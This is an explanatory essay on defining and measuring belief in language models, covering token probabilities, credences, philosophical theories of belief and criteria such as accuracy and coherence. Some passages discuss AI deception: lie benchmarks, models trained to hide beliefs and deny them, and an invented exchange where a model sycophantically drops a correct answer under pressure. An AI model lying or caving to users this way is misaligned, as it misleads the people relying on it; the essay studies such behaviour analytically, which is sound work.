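# Defining belief in language models, and why several methods are needed to study it

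## Language models, propositions and degrees of belief

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and estimates what text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers often describe the models in terms used for human minds, writing that a model believes a patient is ill or that it lied about finishing a task, but these terms have no agreed definition. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who attribute a degree of confidence to a model usually mean it literally. They think it plausible that models have such states, but find the evidence inconclusive and warn that current measurements could be generally wrong even if the states exist.

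Belief in language models is hard to study partly because a model produces several numbers that look like degrees of belief. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the model computes them.

### From text to the next token

To process an unfinished sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", a language model's software first splits it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and gives each token an ID number. An embedding layer then turns each ID into a vector, a long list of numbers that specifies a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to have vectors close to one another.

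The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In most current models, which use a design called the transformer, each layer performs two operations (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). First, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector for "of" can include information from "Paris" and "capital". A small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. The list of numbers at a given layer and token is called an activation. Information travels only from earlier tokens and layers to later ones, and the prediction depends solely on the last token's activation at the last layer, so information about Paris can affect the next word only if it reaches that activation.

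A final step converts this activation into a score, z_t, for every token t in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by dividing each exp(z_t) by the sum of exp(z_k) over all tokens k. To write text, the software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the input and repeats the computation.

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. It holds the user's instructions, the conversation so far and the model's own earlier output, including any step-by-step reasoning. The model's adjustable numbers, or weights, stay the same from one conversation to the next, and a new conversation includes nothing from the last unless someone puts the old text back in. So the same weights can produce different answers about the same fact, depending on what the window contains. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language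 Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) call a model together with one particular text in its window an "instance". They found that an instance's apparent beliefs shift meaningfully as it reasons.

### Pretraining and later training

A model gets its weights in stages. In pretraining, it predicts each next token in a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet. The loss for one prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "France", a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11. An algorithm makes small changes to the weights to lower the loss, until the model's probabilities come close to the frequencies in the text.

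Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions with good responses. They also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. In one common version, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and those predictions become the reward. Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning.

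The two stages pull the probabilities towards different targets. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, make the point with a biased coin. Say it lands heads 60% of the time and the model has to predict a toss. If the model outputs "heads" with probability 0.6, it will be right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. If it always outputs "heads", it will be right in 60%. Training for accuracy therefore favours putting all the probability on "heads", although nobody has learned anything new about the coin. (Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model, which limits the effect.)

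Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are language models rational?* that whether a model can have beliefs depends on whether its training target changes from predicting text to giving truthful answers. A false belief is defective, but an internal state of a purely pretrained model is defective only if it predicts text badly, and a false picture of the world might predict text very well. Later training that rewards truthful answers can make truth part of what the state is for, though they concede that human raters reward what they believe is true, whether or not it is. Herrmann and Levinstein object that a training goal doesn't determine how a model reaches it. They note that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans still track the truth in some domains because doing so helps. Their reply seems right, but it leaves open whether a given model tracks the truth,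 which only experiments can settle.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Philosophers usually treat belief as an attitude to a proposition, which is the claim about the world that a statement expresses. Different sentences can express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) introduces this idea with a German speaker who utters "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker who utters "Snow is white". "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris" also express one proposition, though their token sequences differ.

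Belief also comes in degrees. Someone can believe that the sun will rise tomorrow and that she will go to the gym today, but be much surer of the sunrise. Jackson, in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, describes a credence as something like a level of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. An older tradition ties credences to bets, so that a person with a credence of 0.8 in rain would pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Many philosophers now regard bets as a rough guide to credence at best, because a monk who cares about nothing could be certain of a proposition and still refuse every bet on it.

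For the statement about Paris, these terms distinguish four things. The values below are invented, but a single model could have all of them.

| Quantity | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The token "France" coming straight after "Paris is the capital of" | 0.30 |
| Reported probability | The number in the model's answer when a user asks how likely it is that Paris is the capital of France | 0.80 |
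| Credence | The proposition, as a degree of belief that guides what the model does | 0.98 |
| Truth | The proposition, as a fact about France | True |

The probability of 0.30 does not necessarily reflect doubt about geography, because the sentence could also continue with "fashion" or "the French Republic", and each continuation takes a share of the probability. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) distinguishes the probability of a string from the probability of the idea it represents, since many strings can represent one idea. Writing habits also distort the probabilities. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

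Hofweber and colleagues try to get from tokens to propositions with a question. Ask "Is it the case that Paris is the capital of France?", add up the probabilities of every way of assenting ("yes", "indeed" and so on), do the same for dissent, and set

credence = assent / (assent + dissent).

If assent gets a probability of 0.72, dissent 0.03 and evasive replies 0.25, the credence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.03) = 0.96. The formula applies to any proposition and ignores evasive replies. But the coin example counts against it, because a question calls for the best answer, so a model with a middling credence may still put nearly all its probability on "yes". Keeling and Street describe another method, asking the question a hundred times and counting the answers, which has the same problem. Hofweber and colleagues also accept that their measure fails for a model that has learned to lie.

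Wagner and Abend prefer to ask the model directly for a number, because an accurate answer is then a probability. This avoids the coin problem, but the reply is a string of sampled tokens and can change from one trial to the next. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, warn that the stated number may be unrelated to anything else the model does, and that later training may teach a model to state distorted numbers. Smolin and Wilder describe a model that gives an event a 60% probability and then refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds. A $1 stake that wins $2 has an expected gain of 0.6 × $2 − 0.4 × $1 = $0.80. Either the 60% does not guide the decision or something other than winnings does, and the refusal alone cannot show which. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated probabilities are closer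 to those implied by decisions in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 than in Llama 4 or Qwen 3.6.

A report also differs from a credence in a subtler way. Hofweber and colleagues observe that believing with 99% credence that Paris is in France differs from believing that there is a 99% chance that it is, because the first is a strong attitude to a proposition about a city and the second is an attitude to a proposition about a probability. Not all philosophers accept this distinction. Jackson notes that some reduce credences to beliefs about probability.

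Researchers have compared these numbers mainly by asking which is better calibrated. A set of probabilities is calibrated if, among the statements rated at 80%, about 80% are true. The results conflict. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists one earlier study in which stated numbers did better than token-based ones and another in which token probabilities did better on less common questions. It adds that the ranking can change with the measurement method, even for identical answers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that found stated confidence less reliable and more prone to overconfidence. Even if one kind of number were clearly better calibrated, that would not show that it is the model's credence, because calibration compares a number with the truth rather than with the model's degree of belief. Keeling and Street note, from earlier work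 on honesty, that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. A decision maker can also sincerely hold badly calibrated beliefs.

### Lies and honest errors

Suppose a model outputs "Lyon is the capital of France". If it believes that Lyon is the capital, it has made an error. If it believes that Paris is the capital and intends the user to believe the statement, it has lied. Checking the answer against an atlas cannot distinguish the error from the lie, because the sentence and the facts about France are the same in both cases.

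The traditional definition of lying, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions: a person makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to someone else and intends that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his captors by saying that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. By this definition the prisoner lied, even though what he said was true. Similarly, a model that believed Lyon was the capital of France could lie by answering "Paris".

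Tests of language models adapt this definition in different ways. In *The MASK Benchmark*, a large test of honesty under pressure, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) count a statement as a lie when it differs from what the model believes, and record an inaccuracy when the belief itself is false. They keep the intention to deceive in their definition, but write it into their scenarios and do not check for it separately. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines the probability of lying as the share of a model's answers that are untrue when it has an incentive to mislead. This measure would count ignorance as lying if the model didn't know the answers, so researchers must first establish what the model believes.

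To test a lie detector, researchers need examples of lies, and to confirm that a statement is a lie, they must first establish that the model believes otherwise. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model may be lying, it may have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned to give that answer without any belief behind it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. If a detector finds no lie in such a model, the detector may have missed one or the model may not have lied.

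Evidence that a model holds a belief is better when the belief also affects how the model does other tasks. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to assume that its user is a woman. When translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, the model used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente", but when asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender. The assumption appeared in its written reasoning both times.

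Identifying what a model believes also matters when nobody suspects it of lying. Yamin and colleagues consider a medical system that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The system may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat each question as a burden on the patient. A developer would need a different remedy for each cause.

### Three ways of looking for a belief

A behavioural test uses only a model's outputs. For example, a researcher might ask the model for the capital of France, then ask for directions from Marseille to the French capital, and check that the route ends in Paris. A probe is a small separate classifier that uses the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, to predict whether a statement such as "Paris is the capital of France" or "Lyon is the capital of France" is true. A mechanistic method traces or changes the model's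 computation, for instance by altering an activation partway through the sentence about Paris and observing whether the model's answer changes. Anyone who can send questions to a model can run a behavioural test, even on commercial systems whose weights are private, but probes and mechanistic methods require access to the model's internal numbers.

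## Philosophical accounts of belief and what each asks of a model

Whether a correct answer, a probe's output or an altered activation counts as evidence of belief depends on what a belief is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes several rival accounts, of which four matter most for language models: representationalism, dispositionalism, interpretationism and functionalism. For most human beliefs, the choice between them makes little difference. A person who believes that the shop is shut will say so, stay at home and presumably have something in her brain that explains both. The choice matters more for a language model, because its answers, decisions and activations can be inconsistent with one another.

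An invented conversation shows how. A user asks a model whether 2000 was a leap year, and the model correctly answers yes. The user objects that years ending in 00 are not leap years, which is true of most of them but not of those divisible by 400, such as 2000. The model apologises and agrees that 2000 was an ordinary year. The user then asks how many days there were from 1 February to 1 March 2000, and the model answers 29, which is right only if 2000 was a leap year. Does the model believe that 2000 was a leap year?

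### Four accounts of one conversation

Representationalists hold that believing a proposition means having an internal state that represents it and plays the right role in reasoning and action. Most philosophers of mind accept some version of this view. In Jerry Fodor's version, the state is a sentence in an inner "language of thought" that the believer can use to draw conclusions and choose means to ends. Other representationalists think the states are more like maps. Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for belief in language models belong to the representationalist tradition.

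A representationalist would want to look inside the leap-year model. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations that encodes the fact that 2000 was a leap year, and altering it changes the model's answer from 29 to 28. If that pattern was intact while the model denied the fact, the model probably kept its belief and said something else. But the model may instead have learned separately, from calendars in its training text, that February 2000 had 29 days, in which case the arithmetic is poor evidence of a belief about leap years. Sentence-like storage would make this inconsistency easy to explain, because changing one sentence leaves the others as they were. Map-like storage would make it harder to explain, because moving one feature on a map changes its distance from all the others.

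Failing to find a dedicated pattern for a belief would not show that the model lacks it. Someone who has stored that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, but nobody supposes that she stores each of these beliefs separately. Representationalists often call such beliefs implicit, and one proposal is that a person implicitly believes whatever she can quickly derive from what she has stored.

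For dispositionalists, a belief is a pattern of tendencies, whatever produces it. The encyclopedia's example is Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan in the United States. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is in his head. The relevant tendencies include agreeing with the proposition, showing surprise if it turns out to be false, accepting what follows from it and relying on it in plans. The leap-year model has some of these tendencies and lacks others. Since the pattern can be matched to different degrees, a dispositionalist could reasonably conclude that the model half believes the proposition.

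The denial might not count against belief. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to keep quiet, and dispositionalists expect assent only from someone who wants to reveal her opinion. But this explanation of the model's denial assumes that the model wants something else, such as to avoid disagreement. This is a standard problem for attempts to define belief by outward behaviour, because what a believer does also depends on her other beliefs and desires. A researcher can at least vary the pressure, for example by asking the same question neutrally in the same conversation, and see how much of the pattern remains.

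Interpretationists build the dependence on desires into their definition of belief. In Daniel Dennett's version, an observer takes the "intentional stance", which means attributing beliefs and desires to a system and predicting that it will act rationally on them. A system has a belief if attributing that belief to it captures a pattern in its behaviour that would be hard to predict from its physics or design. For example, when a woman boards up her windows and stocks up on food, the belief that a hurricane may be coming explains acts that would otherwise look unrelated.

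An interpretationist would compare possible attributions for the leap-year model. If the model changed its mind when the user objected, it should have answered 28. If it still believes that 2000 was a leap year but wants to agree with the user, both the denial and the answer of 29 make sense. This second attribution fits the answers better, but it assumes that the model does not notice that 29 contradicts its concession. Dennett and Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, both accept that two attributions may fit equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is right.

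Functionalists define a belief by its typical causes and effects. Perception, or inference from other beliefs, typically causes a belief, which then typically causes sincere assertions and, together with a desire, intentions to act. What the state is made of matters only through its effect on this role, just as a hard drive can use magnetic tape or lasers. Dispositionalism is roughly functionalism without the causes, so in the leap-year case a functionalist would also check what causes the model's answer. A researcher could show the model a realistic calendar in which February 2000 has 28 days. If the model kept answering 29 whatever evidence it received, the state behind the answer would lack one of the usual causes of belief.

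A behavioural test could in principle satisfy a dispositionalist or an interpretationist if it covered enough situations. A representationalist would also want probes and mechanistic experiments, because different internal states could produce the same answers.

### The argument that a next-token predictor cannot believe

Some sceptics would say that the question about leap years is misplaced, because a system that only predicts text cannot have beliefs. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, supply part of the argument. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, which is something a speaker can use the expression to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. Training text contains only the expressions, which they call form, and they argue that form alone does not carry enough information for a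 system to learn what the expressions mean.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. It manages small talk well, but when the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can only send vague praise, because it has never connected "rope" or "coconut" with any object. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

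Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so that prediction has not held up well. A defender of the argument could reply that many of these models have also learned from images and human ratings, which go beyond form. Or she could insist that sensible advice still isn't understanding, but then whether the octopus can give such advice no longer tests understanding.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, similarly argues that a bare model, with no chatbot software around it, does not have beliefs in the full sense. Such a model can complete "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi" by computing which words are likely to come next, but knowing that "Burundi" is likely is different from knowing where Burundi is. The same model can predict that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", where there is no fact to know. For Shanahan, belief in the full sense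 requires the ability to tell truth from falsehood and to revise beliefs in the light of evidence from the world. He argues that the bare model has no access to that world, so its internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot be sensitive to the truth of what it outputs.

Many readers took this to mean that systems built on language models can never have beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects that reading and says the claim was about when it is appropriate to use the word "belief". A simple chatbot cannot go and check whether a pot is full of water. Systems that take in images, retrieve web pages, run code or control a robot come closer to the situations in which people first learned to talk about belief, and each addition reduces the need for caution. Many current systems do several of these things, so by Shanahan's standard the argument applies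 less strongly to them than to the chatbots of 2022.

Herrmann and Levinstein object to Hofweber and colleagues that a training goal doesn't determine how a model reaches it. The same objection applies to the argument about the bare model. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares the model to an investor who cares only about profit. She still has beliefs about companies, because she needs them to make money. Similarly, an ideal agent in decision theory values only utility, a measure of how much it wants each outcome, but it needs probabilities to choose well. Keeping track of what is true might likewise be a good way to predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann do not conclude that models do this, because some environments put little pressure on organisms to form true beliefs, and some even favour organisms that form none.

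Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, add that "next-token predictor" is already a generous description of a system that, at a lower level, only performs numerical calculations. The model's training objective justifies this richer description, and they argue that similar reasoning justifies still richer ones.

The investor example shows that a text predictor need not be insensitive to truth, but it doesn't show that anything inside a model is about Burundi. Levinstein and Herrmann concede that a sceptic could still deny that a model's internal states can be true or false. A state might separate true statements from false ones because it tracks what textbooks tend to assert. Even if the state did work like a belief about Burundi, we would still have to explain what makes it refer to the country and not just to the word, which is the problem of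 grounding.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think the grounding problem is less serious than it looks. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model's activations, so a long causal chain connects cats to the model. A direct link may not be necessary. A barometer reading represents a coming storm although it neither causes the storm nor results from it, since a fall in air pressure causes both. A sufficiently capable reader could also form hypotheses about the world that produced the text, as scientists do about things too small to see. These are good reasons to think that text alone might be enough, but they don't establish what any particular state refers to.

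Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss a requirement close to Shanahan's. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its holder can revise it in response to strong evidence. A model's weights stay fixed after training, which seems to rule out such revision. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that the activations change when new evidence enters the context window, so a model could at least have beliefs that last for one conversation.

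Whether models have communicative intentions is still an open question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain kinds of intention that models cannot plausibly have. But belief does not require meaningful speech. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who reads French sentences aloud phonetically without knowing the language. It is debatable whether her sentences mean anything, but she certainly has beliefs. A model without communicative intentions could likewise have beliefs, although it could not lie on the traditional definition, which requires intending to be believed.

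### Representations and goals

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world. They take five conditions from different theories of mental representation and cite experimental results for each. Their main example is a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board.

| Condition on a representation | Evidence offered |
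|---|---|
| It carries information about the world | A probe can read from the Othello model's activations whether each square is black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7% |
| It affects behaviour | Editing those activations changes the moves the model predicts |
| It supports ordinary patterns of reasoning | The Othello model does equally well in games that begin with an opening move missing from its training data |
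| Its structure mirrors what it represents | In text-only models, the vectors for colour words partly reproduce human judgements of which colours are similar |
| It arose through selection | Training keeps changes to the weights that reduce prediction error, much as evolution keeps useful traits |

The first two results are the most persuasive, because together they show that the model uses the information the probe found. The evidence about reasoning is more mixed. Later work suggests that the Othello model chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles. Other researchers have found that models which learn that A is B often fail to infer that B is A. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a system can meet such conditions to different degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly, but they argue that language models meet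 them to a much higher degree.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less confident about action. Most theories of belief require tendencies to act as well as representations, and interpretationists treat belief and desire as a package. In Robert Stalnaker's version, which they quote, to believe P is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires in a world where P and one's other beliefs were true. Representation theorems formalize the inference of beliefs and desires together from choices. Simon Goldstein has also explored interpretationism with Harvey Lederman. Interpretationists therefore ask whether a chatbot's outputs make most sense as the pursuit of goals.

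Coding agents, language models that can run programs and edit files, provide some of the best evidence that models act on beliefs and desires. Such an agent divides a task into steps, writes code, runs tests and changes its plan when a test fails. It is natural to describe this in terms of what the agent believes about the code and what it wants to achieve. But the user sets the goal, and the agents Goldstein and Levinstein describe begin each session without memory of the last, so no lasting set of beliefs builds up. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training gives models only shallow tendencies, which shift with the prompt.

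Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious problem, because a slight change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently. They suggest two possible replies. The first is that each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. This would explain disagreements between conversations, but the leap-year model contradicted itself within one. The second is that the model may have a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it does not always say what it believes. This fits the leap-year case well, but if any inconsistent answer can be treated as a lie, no answer could count against belief. The explanation therefore needs independent support, such as evidence in the activations that the model still represented the fact while denying it. Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will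 be easier to settle on representationalist terms because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states.

### Quasi-belief

The philosopher David Chalmers proposes the term "quasi-belief" so that researchers can discuss what a model will do without first deciding whether it has real beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that P if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes P. Dennett would say that this is all there is to believing P, whereas Chalmers leaves open whether the system really believes anything. In his lecture *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2026), Chalmers argues that language models are at least "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. On this view, a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the whole model or the hardware it runs on. Smolin and Wilder's notion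 of an instance similarly ties apparent beliefs to a particular context.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the term is too permissive. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would have a quasi-desire to know more about its user, yet the difference between ELIZA and a modern language model does not seem to be one of degree. Congdon adds that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model's beliefs are real. That may be so, but much practical work can go ahead in the meantime. Someone who needs the right number of days in February 2000 wants to know which answer the model will rely on, whatever philosophers conclude. But the term doesn't resolve the leap-year case, because when behaviour supports two interpretations, it is just as unclear which quasi-belief the model has.

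### Acceptance and fragmented belief

Acceptance can look like belief in some tests and not in others. It means treating a proposition as settled for some practical purpose, and it is more voluntary than belief and more closely tied to a context. Scientists can accept a theory as a basis for their research without thinking that it is literally true. Michael Bratman describes a case of belief without acceptance: someone about to climb a ladder may already believe that it is stable, but so much depends on it that she does not accept this until she has checked. A language model may also reason from a proposition that it would reject elsewhere, either in a role-play or because a user has asked it to assume something for the sake of argument. Researchers disagree about whether probes can tell such acceptance from belief.

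The leap-year model at most accepted the user's correction in words. Someone who accepts a proposition for the sake of a conversation also reasons from it in that conversation, so if the model had accepted the correction in this sense, it should have answered 28.

Fragmented belief fits the leap-year model better. A person may be unable to recite the code for her front door yet enter it easily at the keypad, because the information is available to her for only one of the two tasks. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo represent such a mind with several sets of credences, each guiding particular choices, instead of a single set that guides them all. On this description, one set governs what the model says when someone challenges it, and another governs its arithmetic with dates, so neither the denial nor the calculation is the better guide to what the model believes overall. A researcher could bring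 the two together by asking the model how February could have had 29 days in an ordinary year. If the model then corrected its earlier denial and kept to the correction in later questions, the fragments would have merged into something closer to an ordinary belief.

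## Four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief

A researcher looking inside the leap-year model needs a way to recognise a belief in order to decide whether the model has one belief, several fragments or none. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They apply these to a candidate, which is a pattern in the model's activations together with a method of decoding it. The method might be a probe that turns the activations for "Paris is the capital of France" into a number between 0 and 1. A candidate can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them overall, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

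Herrmann and Levinstein want the state to do for the model roughly what beliefs do for people, and to be something researchers can measure and learn from. They start with the model's internal states because they think its behaviour offers too little evidence. If no state meets the conditions, they think talking about the model's beliefs would not be very helpful. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) have since tested models against all four conditions, but what passing would mean depends on the conditions themselves.

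### Accuracy

The decoded verdicts should be reasonably accurate on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. If the candidate gives only yes or no, many of its answers should be right. If it gives credences, they should do well on a strictly proper scoring rule, under which people expect their best score when they report their actual credence.

The Brier score is a popular example. For one proposition it is (t − x)², where x is the credence and t is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. A credence of 0.7 in rain scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Now suppose that a forecaster with this credence considers announcing some other number, x. Her expected score is

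0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x² = (x − 0.7)² + 0.21,

which is lowest when x = 0.7, so she does best by being honest. If the score were simply the distance between x and t, she would expect 0.42 for announcing 0.7 but only 0.30 for announcing 1, and it would pay her to exaggerate. Meteorology needed a rule without this flaw, and according to *Accuracy and Calibration*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, the Brier score began as a way to assess weather predictions.

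Experimenters can pay people according to their Brier scores, but a language model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. Researchers can still score the numbers that a probe decodes from the model's activations, but a good score would not prove that those numbers are the model's credences. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a short version of their earlier paper, Levinstein and Herrmann point out that training penalises the probe, not the model, for bad numbers. The probe may therefore turn whatever information it finds into good probabilities, even if the model has no such credences.

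Accuracy is a condition because beliefs should help explain why a model does well. If a model gives good directions around Paris, true beliefs about Paris would be part of the explanation. If its supposed beliefs about Paris were mostly false, something else would have to be producing the good directions.

Philosophers who study interpretation make a similar assumption, called the principle of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* illustrates it with a linguist who hears a stranger shout "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs past. Whether the stranger holds that sentence true depends on what it means and what he believes, and the linguist knows neither. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argues that she has to work out both together. She can start by assuming that he believes what she would believe in his place, that there is a rabbit. Herrmann and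 Levinstein note that this charity applies to easy questions, such as whether it is raining, and that the speaker can still be wrong about harder ones, such as monetary policy.

A test set for a language model should likewise contain only settled facts that the model is likely to know. This excludes claims such as "humans have free will" and most predictions, although researchers often want to know what a model thinks about them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) examines models' beliefs on subjective questions, so it relies on coherence and consistency instead.

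Settled facts also share many properties besides being true. A state that tracks whether a sentence is "true and easy to verify online", or whether the scientific community accepts it, could match the correct answer on nearly every item without being a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann list several such properties, including "true and contains no negation", and some early probes failed on sentences containing "not".

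The accuracy condition also seems to exclude a model that somebody has deceived. If a developer trained a model only on books in which nearly every statement is false, the model might still draw sensible conclusions from what it read. We would say that a person brought up on those books had false beliefs rather than none. David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) allows for this in its version of charity. Lewis imagines working out the beliefs of a man called Karl from the physical facts about him, and says that we should attribute to Karl even the errors we would have made with his evidence and training.

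Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reasonableness may be the more attractive standard philosophically. They prefer accuracy because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading much of the internet, but easy to check which country Paris is in. They also think that true beliefs explain success better than merely reasonable ones. These reasons are good for a model trained on ordinary text but weaker for the deceived model, because its developer knows exactly what it read. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves say that reasonableness may suit models trained on specially prepared data. A model that is accurate on the test set can still have false beliefs elsewhere, so a researcher can check a decoding method on ordinary facts and then use it to look for the model's mistakes, as Herrmann and Levinstein hope to do.

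### Coherence

The verdicts should also be consistent with one another. Credences should obey the axioms of probability: no credence is below 0, a certain truth gets 1, and the credence that one of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of the credences in each. It follows that the credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. Sentences that mean the same thing, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", should get the same verdict. The decoding method should also handle logical combinations, so if it gives verdicts on "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should give one on the two joined by "and".

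Formal theories of rational belief generally assume this kind of coherence, but Herrmann and Levinstein also have practical reasons for requiring it. A measurement that changes with the wording is unreliable. If a model strongly believed "Seven is larger than two" but doubted "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", it would be hard to say what it thought about the two numbers. Researchers can also test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one of them, so a model's credences in the two possibilities should add up to 1.

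Coherence alone cannot identify belief, because a coherent state need not match the facts. A state could track what is true in a consistent fictional world where Paris is in Italy. The values it assigns to sentences could obey every axiom, stay the same when the wording changes and extend to every combination of sentences, yet the model need not believe any of the fiction. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) studied a leading method that searches activations for something consistent across statements and their negations. They proved that arbitrary features, not just knowledge, can satisfy the method's consistency requirement. They expect later methods to have similar trouble, for instance in distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows.

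When a candidate fails, it is less clear whether the model has no belief or an irrational one. Davidson held that having thoughts at all requires some rationality, so if someone's behaviour is too inconsistent, they have no thoughts to interpret. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being "arational". A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she falls short of a standard of rationality that applies to her, but a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it.

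Hofweber and colleagues argue that it would be odd to demand coherence from a purely pretrained model, just as it would be from a toaster. People contradict one another in the training text, so a model that predicts the text well may have to reproduce the contradictions. Humans may get conflicting evidence too, but it is evidence about a world that contains no contradictions. They argue that training a model for truthfulness brings it under the same standard as humans, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true.

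For credences, they rely on an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.5 that it will not. These add up to 1.2. Lowering each by 0.1 makes them coherent and improves the total Brier score whatever the weather does:

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
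| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible case. If a model's credences are meant to be accurate, this is a reason for them to be coherent. The argument depends on how we measure accuracy. If the score were the plain distance from the truth, both rows would get 0.8 in rain and 1.2 in dry weather, and coherence would bring no advantage. So the argument's defenders have to justify their measure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two attempts that single out the Brier score.

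Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence as a standard that beliefs ought to meet, and they deliberately leave it out of their definition of credence. Herrmann and Levinstein make it part of what qualifies a state as a belief. The two views are closer in practice, because Herrmann and Levinstein do not expect perfect coherence from models any more than from people. Small departures could be irrationality in a model that has beliefs, but large ones would make it doubtful that the model has beliefs at all. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence in the models it examined. But their credences generally needed only modest adjustments to become coherent, which looks more like imperfect belief than an absence of belief.

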